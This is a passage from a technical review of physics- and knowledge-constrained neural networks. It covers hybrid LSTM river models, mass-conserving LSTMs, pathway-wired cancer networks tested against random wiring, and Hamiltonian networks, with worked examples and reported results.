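Without the LSTM, NonSense damped the rain too much because three storages in a row each smoothed it. Plots of the hybrid show that the level of its baseflow storage hardly moved, which Álvarez Chaves and colleagues interpret as the LSTM using the recession parameter to skip that storage. The LSTM also kept the soil's capacity S_max close to its actual content S_u each day. This made S_u/S_max close to 1 in the soil equation, so q_out was close to q_in and water left the soil almost as soon as it entered. The hybrid's soil capacity averaged 83.5 mm, compared with a fixed 398.6 mm in the unaided model. With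 two of the three storages bypassed, the hybrid behaved like a single storage with a delay.

The LSTM changed SHM in a similar way in this basin, leaving its baseflow storage unused and sending most of the water through the fast-flow storage, though both storages kept their names. The unaided SHM had already predicted the flow fairly well, and steering improved the predictions only slightly, so comparing predicted flows would not have revealed the change. Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, call it "risky at best" to claim that a model is interpretable because of its prescribed structure.

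The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of the 671 basins, while SHM had the lowest in only 8 basins. Median entropy was −151 for the plain LSTM, −128 for steered NonSense, −113 for steered SHM and −111 for the steered single bucket. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues conclude that the physical structures generally made prediction harder and that the LSTM had to make up for them.

This ranking is weaker evidence than the plots. Differential entropy depends on scale, and multiplying all 64 hidden states by 0.7 lowers it by 64 × 0.357 ≈ 23, which is the gap between the plain LSTM and steered NonSense. A network can shrink its hidden states and enlarge the weights applied to them with little effect on its predictions, so some of the difference may be unrelated to physics. The researchers also acknowledge that the comparison assumes equally accurate models, which does not hold across the whole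 data set. NonSense probably had the lowest entropy among the hybrids because it was the easiest to reshape, and the single bucket had the highest because the LSTM had only two parameters to adjust. When the researchers let only β vary in SHM and fixed the other seven parameters, the entropy rose above that of the fully steered SHM, and the predictions were only slightly better than with no steering.

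### An LSTM that conserves water

Physical knowledge can also go into the memory itself. Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, changed the LSTM so that its cells hold an amount of water and the gates only move water about. With x the day's rain and c the list of cell contents, a day's calculation is

m = R · c_{t−1} + i · x

c_t = (1 − o) ⊙ m, h_t = o ⊙ m

The input gate i divides the rain among the cells, and its entries add up to 1. The matrix R moves water between cells, and each of its columns adds up to 1. The output gate o releases a share of each cell's water as h. Temperature, radiation and other weather variables influence the gates but never enter the cells.

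Suppose two cells hold 30 and 10 mm of water. If R moves 10% of the first cell's water to the second and 20% of the second's to the first, they hold 29 and 11 mm. Five millimetres of rain, divided 3 to 2, raise them to 32 and 13 mm. Output gates of 0.1 and 0.5 then release 3.2 and 6.5 mm and leave 28.8 and 6.5 mm. The released and remaining water add up to 45 mm, which is the original 40 mm plus the rain. Conservation is a hard constraint that holds for any weights, because each column of R and the entries of i always add up to 1, and the shares o and 1 − o account for all the water in each cell.

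Hoedt and colleagues first tested the network on adding up marked numbers in a long list, a task in which the running total is conserved. They trained it to add two numbers between 0 and 0.5 from lists of 100. When they tested it on ten numbers of up to 2.5 from lists of 500, its mean squared error was 4.0, compared with 54.6 for an ordinary LSTM. So the constraint helps a great deal with extrapolation when a quantity is exactly conserved. On a large hydrology benchmark, they report the best predictions of peak flows up to that time. They also call the cell states interpretable because they correlate with real-world processes, but that is weak support, since the soil storage of the NonSense hybrid also correlated well with soil moisture.

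### When the rainfall record is wrong

Measurements of a river basin may not balance, even though the basin itself conserves water. Suppose 1,000 mm of rain falls in a typical year, of which 400 mm evaporates and 600 mm reaches the river. If the recorded rainfall is 1,150 mm and the model cannot evaporate more than 450 mm, it must send 700 mm to the river whatever its other parameters are. If the recorded rainfall is only 550 mm, no model that conserves it can keep predicting 600 mm of flow. An ordinary LSTM can learn to correct for either error. As with the leaking tank, the conservation law is true, but a model that applies it to these measurements is misspecified.

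The mass-conserving LSTM can handle only one of these two errors. Some of its cells collect water that never becomes river flow, to account for evaporation and other unmeasured losses. These cells can also absorb surplus rain, but the network cannot create missing rain.

The hydrologist Keith Beven had suggested that bad data of this kind might explain why LSTMs outperform traditional river models. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested this on about 530 US basins with two rainfall data sets, Daymet and NLDAS, whose totals disagree. Daymet probably overestimates rain in the eastern US. Their traditional model was SAC-SMA, a bucket model that they calibrated separately for each basin.

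| Rainfall data | Ordinary LSTM, median NSE | Mass-conserving LSTM, median NSE | SAC-SMA, median NSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Enforcing conservation lowered the LSTM's score by 0.01 with the biased rainfall and not at all with the other data set. On a related score, the Kling–Gupta efficiency, the ordinary LSTM was better in 323 basins and the mass-conserving one in 208 when both used Daymet. With NLDAS, the ordinary LSTM was better in 249 and the mass-conserving one in 282. These counts fit the idea that conservation hurts most when the rainfall is biased. The bucket model also conserves water, but it trailed the mass-conserving LSTM by 0.11 and 0.07, so most of its disadvantage must come from its other equations.

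Frame and colleagues conclude that conservation explains only a small part of the gap between LSTMs and traditional models, but the size of that part depends on the measure. They also computed mutual information, which is how much information the predicted flow gives about the measured flow. With Daymet, it was 0.40 for the ordinary LSTM, 0.37 for the mass-conserving one and 0.33 for the traditional model SAC-SMA. By this measure, conservation accounts for nearly half of the gap at most, since other features of the mass-conserving design may also lower its score.

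Both networks did better with Daymet than with NLDAS, although Daymet is probably more biased. SAC-SMA did worse with Daymet. Daymet's errors vary from place to place, but they are regular enough for a network trained on many basins to learn them. Frame and colleagues still consider strict conservation necessary in long climate simulations, where small unexplained losses in each basin could gradually drain the global water cycle.

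### Few years of data

The case for physical structure is stronger when data are scarce. Li and Zhao (2024), in *Robustness of the long short-term memory network in rainfall-runoff prediction*, trained separate models for each of 531 US catchments on 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 years of records, with ten random starts each. They scored them by the Kling–Gupta efficiency:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (a − 1)² + (b − 1)²]

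Here r is the correlation between predicted and measured flow, a is the ratio of their standard deviations, and b is the ratio of their means. A perfect prediction scores 1.

With three years of data, the median KGE was 0.580 for the mass-conserving LSTM and 0.493 for the ordinary one. With nine years, it was 0.660 and 0.649. The mass-conserving network was significantly better in 55% of the catchments with three years of data and in 37% with nine. Its score also varied less between random starts, with a standard deviation of 0.044 compared with 0.146 for the ordinary LSTM when both had one year of data. A test of data efficiency needs learning curves like these. The gap between the two networks narrows with more data, as it should if the conservation law supplies information that more data would also provide.

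The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of conserving mass. The mass-conserving network had 20 hidden states and the ordinary one had 50, and a smaller network may overfit less on three years of data. Li and Zhao found a similar pattern with other settings on 50 catchments, which makes network size a less likely explanation. However, they didn't include a control network with an equally restrictive but unphysical rule.

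The result also applies specifically to training on one catchment at a time. Li and Zhao note that LSTMs perform better when trained on many catchments together, and that physical constraints then tend to help less. Where records from other rivers are available, they can replace much of what the conservation law contributes.

### Floods larger than any in the training data

Physical structure might also help models predict floods larger than those in the training data. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) trained models on 531 US basins, using only years without a flood above the five-year level, which a river exceeds about once in five years. They tested the models on the years with larger floods. In their hybrid, the network changed the water-balance model less than in the one for Britain. An LSTM set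 the parameters of 16 parallel copies of HBV, a widely used bucket model, and only two of the 13 parameters in each copy could vary over time.

Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone. The LSTM's errors were slightly smaller than the hybrid's for flood peaks up to the 25-year level. For rarer floods, the hybrid more often had the smaller median error, but the differences between the two models were smaller than those between random starts of the same model. No model predicted the largest floods well, with errors close to 60% of the measured peak.

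The hybrid produced higher peaks than the LSTM because an LSTM's hidden states lie between −1 and 1, and a linear layer turns them into flow. A trained LSTM therefore has a maximum flow it can predict, however much rain falls. In the hybrid, a bucket's outflow keeps growing with the water in it. This is an advantage of the physical structure, although it did not lead to clearly better predictions in these tests.

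### Rivers without gauges and variables without labels

Many rivers have no flow records, so a model must predict their flow from what it learned on other rivers. Ji, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning*, cite earlier work in which hybrids generalised better than LSTMs in regions with little data. Their own hybrid combines a neural network with HBV and a model of how water travels downstream. They trained it on basins smaller than 50,000 km² and tested it on 61 large rivers not used in training. For the 28 with little human interference, its average error in mean annual runoff was 32 mm, compared with 62 and 75 mm for two established global water models. These figures show the value of learning from thousands of basins, but they do not show how much the physics contributed, because the established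 models also conserve mass.

The physical structure lets the model estimate quantities for which it had no training labels. Ji and colleagues found shifts of up to about 20% between 2001 and 2020 in the share of rain that evaporates and in the share of river flow that comes from groundwater. A plain LSTM trained on river flow outputs neither share.

The estimate of the evaporating share is better supported than that of the groundwater share. Over many years a basin's storage changes little, so evapotranspiration is roughly rainfall minus river flow. If the rainfall record is right, flow data can determine the evaporating share, and Ji and colleagues could check its trends indirectly by comparing simulated and observed trends in the ratio of flow to rainfall. Their model explained more than 40% of the variation in these trends between rivers, compared with less than 13% for most established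 models. No such balance determines the groundwater share. A river carrying 3 mm a day could receive 2 mm from groundwater and 1 mm from fast runoff, or the reverse. How fast the flow falls after rain helps to distinguish the two, but less so if a network can change the recession constants.

Wang and Gupta (2026), in *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent*, built models from small mass-conserving units and fitted them, along with small LSTMs, to each of 513 US catchments separately. The median score, based on KGE, was 0.83 when they allowed one storage, 0.89 with two and 0.90 with five. A traditional layout and a neural layout led to the same number of storages in about 75% of catchments but to the same specific architecture in only 34%. Some units began as models of snow and others as models of soil, but training on river flow could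 change what each one did, so Wang and Gupta advise against treating the units as literal stores of snow and soil water.

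## Gene pathways used as a network's wiring

Replacing a river model with an implausible one changes several things at once, including which storages exist and how easily a network can reshape them. Cancer researchers have a cleaner control because many of their networks are wired from lists of genes that work together, and they can scramble a list without changing the rest of the network.

A pathway is a group of genes whose products cooperate on one job in the cell, such as repairing DNA or passing on a growth signal. Databases such as Reactome and KEGG list hundreds or thousands of them. Pathways are domain knowledge rather than physical law. Conservation of water holds in every river, whereas a pathway list records what biologists have found so far, pooled from many kinds of cell. It omits genes that nobody has annotated and may include links that do not operate in the tissue under study.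 This case belongs here because its controls are better than those in most of physics.

### From a database to a set of connections

Let x hold the measured activity of each gene in a tumour. A pathway layer computes one number per pathway:

h = f((M ⊙ W) x)

W holds the trained weights and f is a simple nonlinear function. The mask M contains a one where the database places a gene in a pathway and a zero everywhere else, so multiplying W by M entry by entry removes every connection missing from the database. Their absence is a hard constraint, but training sets the remaining weights freely.

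The best-known example is P-NET, which predicts from genetic data whether a prostate cancer has spread. According to *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis*, each gene node receives three inputs, for mutations, extra copies and lost copies of that gene, and five further layers represent pathways and processes from Reactome, connected according to the database's hierarchy. P-NET has 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways and was trained on 1,013 patients (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023, *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*).

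Since each node represents a named gene or pathway, researchers can rank the nodes by their contribution to the prediction and interpret the ranking biologically. *Using interpretable deep learning to model cancer dependencies* makes the strong claim that hidden layers wired by Reactome can represent actual signalling pathways, whereas ordinary networks and networks with random gene groups cannot.

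### The same networks with random pathways

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, collected published pathway networks and managed to run 15 of them. They built a second version of each with random associations between genes and pathways, keeping the number of connections per node the same, and trained both versions on 20 random splits of the original study's data. Where a study had not published its settings, they tuned them on the biological version and reused them for the random one, which if anything favours the biological version.

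The table shows seven of the 15. AUC is the chance that a network ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The C-index is the equivalent for survival times, and R² is the share of variance the predictions explain.

| Network | Predicts | Measure | Database pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Spread of prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.896 |
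| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| PathGNN | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| MPVNN | Survival time | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |

The random version was significantly better for the last three networks, and the other 12 showed no significant difference. Those three differences were only 0.005 to 0.013, too small to justify preferring random wiring. Some of the noisier comparisons could have missed a small benefit from biological wiring, since PASNet's score varied by about 0.07 between splits. But a real and general benefit should have given the database version the higher average in most cases, and it had the higher average in only four of the 15.

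Two further checks make luck an unlikely explanation. For five networks, Caranzano and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 different randomisations and found that their original random wiring was typical. They also removed the most predictive genes step by step, in case a few strong genes were hiding the value of the pathways, but the pathway and random versions performed similarly throughout.

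Li, Hostallero and Emad (2023) reached much the same result in an earlier study of drug response, *Interpretable deep learning architectures for improving drug response prediction performance*. They tested four pathway models on 959 cancer cell lines, with three pathway databases and three ways of holding out data. For most of the models, random pathways of the same sizes performed comparably to the real ones. In most set-ups, an ordinary fully connected network was the most accurate.

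### Sparsity as a rival explanation

If scrambled pathways predict as well as real ones, any advantage over an ordinary network must come from something the two versions share. Caranzano and colleagues propose sparsity, the share of possible connections that the mask removes, which is usually 97–99% in these networks. The KEGG data of Li and colleagues has 5,511 genes and 332 pathways, so a full layer between them would need about 1.8 million weights. At 97–99% sparsity, 18,000 to 55,000 remain. P-NET has 27,687 inputs and about a thousand patients, so a dense network of that width would easily overfit. A mask limits overfitting whether or not its gene groups are biologically meaningful.

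A wrong mask does no harm here, unlike the wrong constraint on the leaking tank. A likely reason is that many genes rise and fall together, so a random group of a hundred genes carries much of the same information as a real pathway. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that the databases also contribute, because their annotations cover only some genes and are static, while pathways change with the state of the cell and the course of a disease.

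They also tested sparsity by training five of the networks with random wiring at sparsity levels from 60% to 99%. The level set by the database was never significantly better than the best random level, and for two networks, BINN and DeepKEGG, it was significantly worse. This comparison somewhat favors random wiring, because they compared the levels on the test data, and the best of several levels will look good partly by chance.

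The evidence that biology is not the source of the gains is therefore stronger than the evidence that sparsity helps. In the drug-response tests of Li and colleagues, the dense network usually outperformed the sparse one. Sparsity probably helps when there are few patients and many inputs, and may do little otherwise. Caranzano and colleagues did not vary the number of patients, so correct pathways might still help when there are fewer patients than in these studies.

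### Disease markers found without biology

Caranzano and colleagues then asked whether the random networks had lost the interpretability that motivated the design. They ranked the input features of DeepKEGG by importance and compared the top 100 with a catalogue of known tumour genes. The database version had 21 matches and the random version had 20. In PINNet, genes with a known link to Alzheimer's disease contributed significantly to the predictions of both versions.

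A list of plausible disease genes is therefore no evidence that a network's pathways are meaningful. Random networks still receive real gene activity data, and a gene whose activity differs between patients and healthy people will be useful through almost any wiring. Some papers validate pathway networks by pointing to well-known cancer genes among the top results, but scrambled networks also rank such genes highly.

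The experiment ranked genes and other input features, so it provides less evidence about the pathway nodes themselves. A node in the random network stands for an arbitrary group, so its activation cannot be right or wrong. Testing whether the nodes of a correctly wired network carry the right values requires a case in which those values are known.

### The teacher–student test

The May 2026 preprint *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* tests whether a pathway network can recover the true pathway activity from outputs alone. A teacher network with pathway wiring and known weights generates the labels, and a student network with the same wiring trains on the teacher's inputs and outputs. Because the wiring matches and the data contain no noise, the student should recover the true activity if any pathway network can.

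The students reproduced the teacher's outputs perfectly but recovered neither the gene-to-pathway weights nor the pathway activations. This held for classification, regression and survival prediction, and across different depths and biological structures. Errors in the database cannot be the cause, because the students' wiring was correct. The preprint attributes the failure to non-identifiability.

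Two pathways that share a gene are enough to see how this happens. Pathway A contains genes 1 and 2, pathway B contains genes 2 and 3, and the output is their sum:

A = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, B = b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

y = A + B = a₁x₁ + (a₂ + b₂)x₂ + b₃x₃

Gene 2 affects the output only through a₂ + b₂. Suppose the teacher has a₂ = 3 and b₂ = 1, and the student ends up with a₂ = 0 and b₂ = 4. The other two weights are 1 in both networks. For a patient with gene activities of 1, 2 and 1:

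| | Pathway A | Pathway B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Student | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The student and teacher give the same output for every possible patient, but someone interpreting the student would conclude that pathway B drives the disease, when in the teacher it is mostly A. The example is linear, but it also holds exactly for ReLU, the common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, as long as all the weights and activities are positive. Other activation functions can in principle make the outputs differ, but the difference is small where those functions are nearly linear.

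Even when pathways share no genes, the milder a · b ambiguity remains between the weights into a node and the weights out of it, so the size of an activation can't be interpreted by itself.

The data do determine the total effect of each gene, which may be why the gene rankings survived randomisation. In the example, a measurement would supply the missing constraint. If a laboratory measured pathway A in this patient and got 7, then a₂ would have to be 3. According to the preprint, the training objectives of widely used pathway networks do not constrain the weights or activations, and without constraints that enforce identifiability, the networks' interpretability comes from their design and not from what they learn.

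### What retraining does to P-NET

The same weakness also appears with real patient data. Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET 50 times from different random starting weights. Accuracy stayed about the same, but many importance scores changed, and in two layers the node ranked first in the published network ranked second in the retrained ones. For another pathway network, DTox, the correlation between the scores of two training runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98.

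Next they shuffled the labels among the patients, which left nothing to learn. Some nodes still received high scores, similar in scale to the real ones, and they were largely the same nodes in every run. These scores reflected the wiring, with high scores going to nodes that many inputs could reach, directly or through other nodes. Esser-Skala and Fortelny therefore subtracted this background from the real scores. After the correction, AR, the gene for the receptor that responds to male hormones, remained important for prostate cancer, which fits the medical literature. TP53, a gene with many functions that tends to turn up in all kinds of analysis, fell below its background score.

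Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET on four cancers. The raw scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.83 between cancers, which means that much of what looked like a finding about one disease was a property of the network. After correction, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.47. Few groups had run such checks. Of the 25 pathway-style models they reviewed, one had been trained in replicates and one had been compared with shuffled labels.

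### Knowledge-primed networks

*Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (Fortelny and Bock, 2020) provides the best evidence for biological wiring. Each node in its networks is a protein or gene, and each connection is a documented case of one regulating another. The main network predicts from the gene activity of a single immune cell whether its T cell receptor, the protein that detects foreign molecules, has been stimulated. Its median AUC was 0.984. Dense networks with the same number of nodes scored between 0.948 and 0.985, and the best of them had 151 times as many connections.

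Fortelny and Bock compared the structure of this network with that of 50 randomly thinned ones that had the same number of connections. The biological network had more shortcuts between distant layers, more highly connected hubs, and nodes that could each reach only a few inputs. Because the comparison covered only graph structure, it does not show that biological wiring predicts better than random sparse wiring or that its nodes are more meaningful.

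In a separate control, Fortelny and Bock shuffled the network's connections while keeping its global structure, then retrained it. The shuffled networks generally predicted worse. This conflicts with the results of Caranzano and colleagues, whose 15 networks did not include Fortelny and Bock's. Connections between individual proteins may carry more usable information than pathway membership. However, the control covered only one network on one well-understood signalling system, so it would need repeating elsewhere.

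The comparison with shuffled networks was less favourable for interpretation. Before correction for the wiring, the shuffled networks gave high weights to known regulators of the receptor about as often as the real network did. After the correction, the real network was among the best, and the shuffled networks that matched it were those most similar to it. This is some evidence that correct connections help identify the receptor's regulators.

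Fortelny and Bock had also noticed the instability that the teacher–student test later made precise. In a simulated network with two redundant nodes, the nodes' weights had a correlation of −0.79 across training runs, so when one node's weight was large, the other's tended to be small. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen nodes during training, raised the correlation to 0.99. This makes the result reproducible but not necessarily right. In the example of the shared gene, a penalty on squared weights would give a₂ = 2 and b₂ = 2 in every run, producing activations of 5 and 5 when the true values are 7 and 3.

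### Networks that prune false connections

Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, tested whether training can correct a faulty database. Their network, LEMBAS, simulates how signals travel through a cell. They added 100 random connections to the database's wiring, trained the network, and calculated roughly the average size of the false weights divided by the average size of the database weights. This ratio is 0 if training removes the false connections completely and 1 if it treats both kinds alike.

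The tests used one synthetic data set and two from macrophages, a type of immune cell. Each was combined with three strengths of the penalty on large weights, with 50 models for each of the nine combinations. The ratio was below 1 in seven of them. So the database connections fit the data better than random ones, which counts against the idea that the wiring is arbitrary. The result also means researchers can include doubtful connections without much risk.

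Both exceptions came from the larger macrophage data set, at the two weaker penalties, one of which gave the best predictions. Tuning for accuracy, as nearly everyone does, would have selected a network that did not prune. Pruning also does little to resolve the ambiguity between pathways. Training can shrink the weight of a gene that has no effect on the output, but in the shared-gene example both connections are real and only the split between them is wrong. On the synthetic data, where the true weights are known, better pruning went with more accurate weights, but the correlation was only −0.379. Nordenstorm and colleagues call the test necessary but insufficient.

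### A parallel in language models

A similar warning applies to sparse wiring in language models, which doesn't come from a database. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code with as few as one in a thousand weights nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they deleted nodes until only a small circuit that could still do the task was left. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models, and some are easy to follow, such as one that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Deleting a circuit from the full model made it much worse at the task.

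A circuit can seem interpretable but be unfaithful, meaning that it does not work the way the full model does. For example, suppose a model must choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. If the two names in the pruning examples always differ in gender, a circuit can succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. In one weight-sparse model, pruning often returned such a circuit, which failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right about 81% of the time. Random controls are also useful because several standard interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

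## Energy conservation in models of motion

The energy of a frictionless pendulum is constant. Since 2019, researchers have built energy conservation into networks that predict motion, and these networks usually make better long forecasts than plain ones. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested the built-in assumptions separately and concluded that energy conservation contributed little to the improvement.

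### A mass on a spring

Physicists describe a moving object by its position q and its momentum p, which is mass times velocity. The Hamiltonian H(q, p) is a function that gives the total energy of each state. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k,

H = ½kq² + p²/2m

The first term is the potential energy in the stretched spring and the second is the kinetic energy. Hamilton's equations turn this single function into the motion:

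dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For the spring, Hamilton's equations give dq/dt = p/m, which is the velocity, and dp/dt = −kq, which is the force. If k = m = 1, the state travels around a circle in the plane of q and p, and the energy H is half the squared radius.

A plain network for this task receives q and p and returns dq/dt and dp/dt as two separate outputs. A numerical solver then adds up many small steps. Suppose the network's rates are wrong by 1%, so that dq/dt = p + 0.01q and dp/dt = −q + 0.01p. Then dH/dt = 0.02H, so the circle becomes a slow outward spiral, and after ten swings the energy is 3.5 times its starting value.

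### One output instead of two

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained a network that returns one number, Ĥ(q, p). Automatic differentiation supplies its derivatives, and Hamilton's equations convert them into rates. The loss compares these with the observed rates:

L = (∂Ĥ/∂p − dq/dt)² + (∂Ĥ/∂q + dp/dt)²

Training needs no energy labels. In the motion that the network predicts, Ĥ is constant by the chain rule:

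dĤ/dt = (∂Ĥ/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂Ĥ/∂p)(dp/dt)

= (∂Ĥ/∂q)(∂Ĥ/∂p) − (∂Ĥ/∂p)(∂Ĥ/∂q) = 0

Conservation of Ĥ is therefore a hard constraint, apart from small errors from the numerical solver. But the true energy H stays constant in the predicted motion only to the extent that Ĥ matches it. Some models of atomic forces use the same approach and compute every force as a derivative of one energy.

### What the learned energy means

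Adding a constant to Ĥ changes neither derivative, so the data cannot determine that constant. This is harmless because physicists choose the zero point of energy freely. Two functions with the same derivatives throughout the region the data cover can differ only by a constant, so Ĥ is otherwise fully determined there, unlike most latent variables.

The result depends on having true momentum as an input. If the data contain the velocity v instead, the spring obeys dq/dt = v and dv/dt = −(k/m)q, and the network learns ½v² + ½(k/m)q². This is the energy divided by the mass, and the motion alone does not determine the mass. For two bodies of different mass joined by a spring, no function Ĥ of positions and velocities reproduces the motion.

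When a network has to find its own coordinates, the quantity it conserves corresponds more loosely to physical energy. Greydanus and colleagues also trained a network on images of a pendulum. An autoencoder compressed each pair of frames into two latent variables, and an extra loss term pushed one of them to resemble the change in the other. The network conserved an energy-like quantity, in coordinates that only resembled position and momentum. Chung, Bu and Verma (2026) point out more generally in *Physics-Conforming Latent Twins* that finding a latent variable for a physical quantity and enforcing its conservation are separate tasks.

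Conservation alone does not identify the energy. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to return a number that stays constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories. Any function of the energy, such as its square or its cosine, would qualify. For a pendulum and a mass on a spring, the squared correlation between the learned number and the true energy was below 0.001. Adding a small loss term that compared the learned number with the true energy at the start of each trajectory raised the squared correlation to at least 0.996, but that term uses the true energy as a label.

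### Kinetic and potential energy

In many mechanical systems, the Hamiltonian is separable, meaning that it is the sum of a kinetic energy T(p) and a potential energy V(q). Khoo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, built this knowledge into the data, the loss and the architecture in turn:

- If the data contain the states (q₁, p₁) and (q₂, p₂), separability gives the rates at the unmeasured state (q₁, p₂). The value of dq/dt comes from the second measurement and dp/dt from the first, so the researchers can generate extra training examples for free.
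- A penalty on ∂²Ĥ/∂q∂p pushes the network towards separability, because this mixed derivative is zero for any separable function.
- Two smaller networks, one for p and one for q, make separability exact when their outputs are added.

Training used 512 samples from each of five simulated systems, with 20 random starts. All three versions had lower errors than an ordinary Hamiltonian network. The generated data helped most, and the two-network design trained fastest. Combining the two gave the best trade-off between accuracy and speed. In one run on the chaotic Hénon–Heiles system, the combination reduced position error from 0.176 to 0.070 and energy error from 0.099 to 0.019.

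After training, the two small networks give the kinetic energy T and the potential energy V separately. Adding a constant to one and subtracting it from the other leaves their sum unchanged, so Khoo and colleagues set both to zero at the origin before comparing them with the true energies. They did not make this comparison for the ordinary Hamiltonian network, which they consider impossible to split into T and V. But for a separable system, any accurate Ĥ also gives the potential energy, as Ĥ(q, 0) − Ĥ(0, 0), so the main benefit of the separable design is probably its accuracy.

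The Hamiltonian form does not ensure that the learned energy Ĥ is close to the true energy H. Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026), in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, point out that ordinary networks favour smooth functions and miss fine detail in the energy. Their network adds up separate energies for the interactions in the system. It predicted long trajectories more accurately than other structure-preserving models and was more reliable at energies absent from training.

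### The first experiments

Greydanus and colleagues compared their network with a plain one of the same depth and width on five tasks. For the ideal spring and pendulum, the training set had only 25 trajectories of 30 noisy observations each. The test error measures how well the network predicts single rates of change. The energy error compares the energy of a long simulated run with the true energy. All values are in thousandths.

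| Task | Test error, plain | Test error, Hamiltonian | Energy error, plain | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
| Ideal pendulum | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Real pendulum | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |
| Two orbiting bodies | 0.030 | 0.0028 | 63 | 0.039 |
| Images of a pendulum | 17 | 18 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

On three of the five tasks, the two networks predicted single rates about equally well, and the Hamiltonian network was better only in the long runs. With two orbiting bodies, it was also ten times better at predicting single rates.

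On the real pendulum, which had a little friction, the Hamiltonian network's test error was almost three times the plain network's because the Hamiltonian network cannot represent a loss of energy. Greydanus and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of the design. The constraint was misspecified, like the mass balance of the leaking tank. The experiments did not vary the amount of training data, so they provide little evidence about data efficiency.

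### Removing the assumptions one at a time

A Hamiltonian network differs from a plain one in several ways. Gruver and colleagues studied these differences separately using a neural ODE, a plain network that predicts rates of change and trains on the trajectories a solver computes from those rates. Their main test systems were simulated pendulums with several rigid links, described by angles, and simulated pendulums with several springs, described by Cartesian coordinates. They tested forecasts 20 times as long as the training trajectories and plotted the errors, mostly over five random starts.

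They began with energy conservation. If e is the error in a network's predicted rates, the true energy in its simulated motion changes at the rate

dH/dt = ∇H · e

because the correct part of the motion leaves H unchanged. The energy error can therefore grow at most in proportion to time and to the size of e, whether or not the network is Hamiltonian. In the experiments, it grew roughly linearly for both kinds. The Hamiltonian networks forecast the trajectories better, but their energy errors were no smaller than those of neural ODEs with equally accurate trajectories. Conserving Ĥ guarantees little about H, since small errors in slope add up. A slope error of 0.01 over a distance of 10 makes Ĥ wrong by 0.1.

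The second candidate was symplectic structure. In Hamiltonian motion, a patch of starting states in the plane of q and p may change shape but keeps its area. With one position and one momentum, this means that

∂(dq/dt)/∂q + ∂(dp/dt)/∂p = 0

The faulty spring network above violates the condition, since its sum is 0.02. Conversely, any motion that satisfies the general form of the condition has a Hamiltonian. Gruver and colleagues could therefore use a penalty to impose Hamiltonian structure on a neural ODE, without having the network output an energy. Even at its best strength, the penalty brought negligible benefit, and in some cases runs that violated the condition less had larger forecast errors.

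The third candidate, second-order structure, made most of the difference. Velocity is by definition the rate of change of position, so a network does not need to learn dq/dt. Gruver and colleagues fixed dq/dt = v and trained the neural ODE to predict only the acceleration. Its forecasts improved greatly and came close to those of the Hamiltonian networks. Many later Hamiltonian networks already contained this structure, because their designers wrote the energy as

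H = ½ pᵀM⁻¹p + V(q)

where M holds the masses. Hamilton's equations then give dq/dt = M⁻¹p automatically. Hamiltonian networks without this form, like the original one of 2019, did much worse than those with it.

### Why angles favour the Hamiltonian

A gap remained for systems described by angles. Take a pendulum with two links of unit length and mass, and let Δ = θ₁ − θ₂ be the difference between their angles. The Hamiltonian is

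H = (p₁² − 2p₁p₂ cos Δ + 2p₂²) / (2 + 2 sin²Δ) − 2g cos θ₁ − g cos θ₂

while the acceleration of the first link alone is

θ̈₁ = [g cos Δ sin θ₂ − 2g sin θ₁ − sin Δ (θ̇₂² + θ̇₁² cos Δ)] / (1 + sin²Δ)

and the second link needs another formula of similar length. A network that learns H has one function to fit instead of two. For spring pendulums in Cartesian coordinates, the energy and the accelerations are about equally simple, and there the gap vanished or slightly favoured the neural ODE with second-order structure. What helps with angles, on this account, is that the energy is an easier function to learn.

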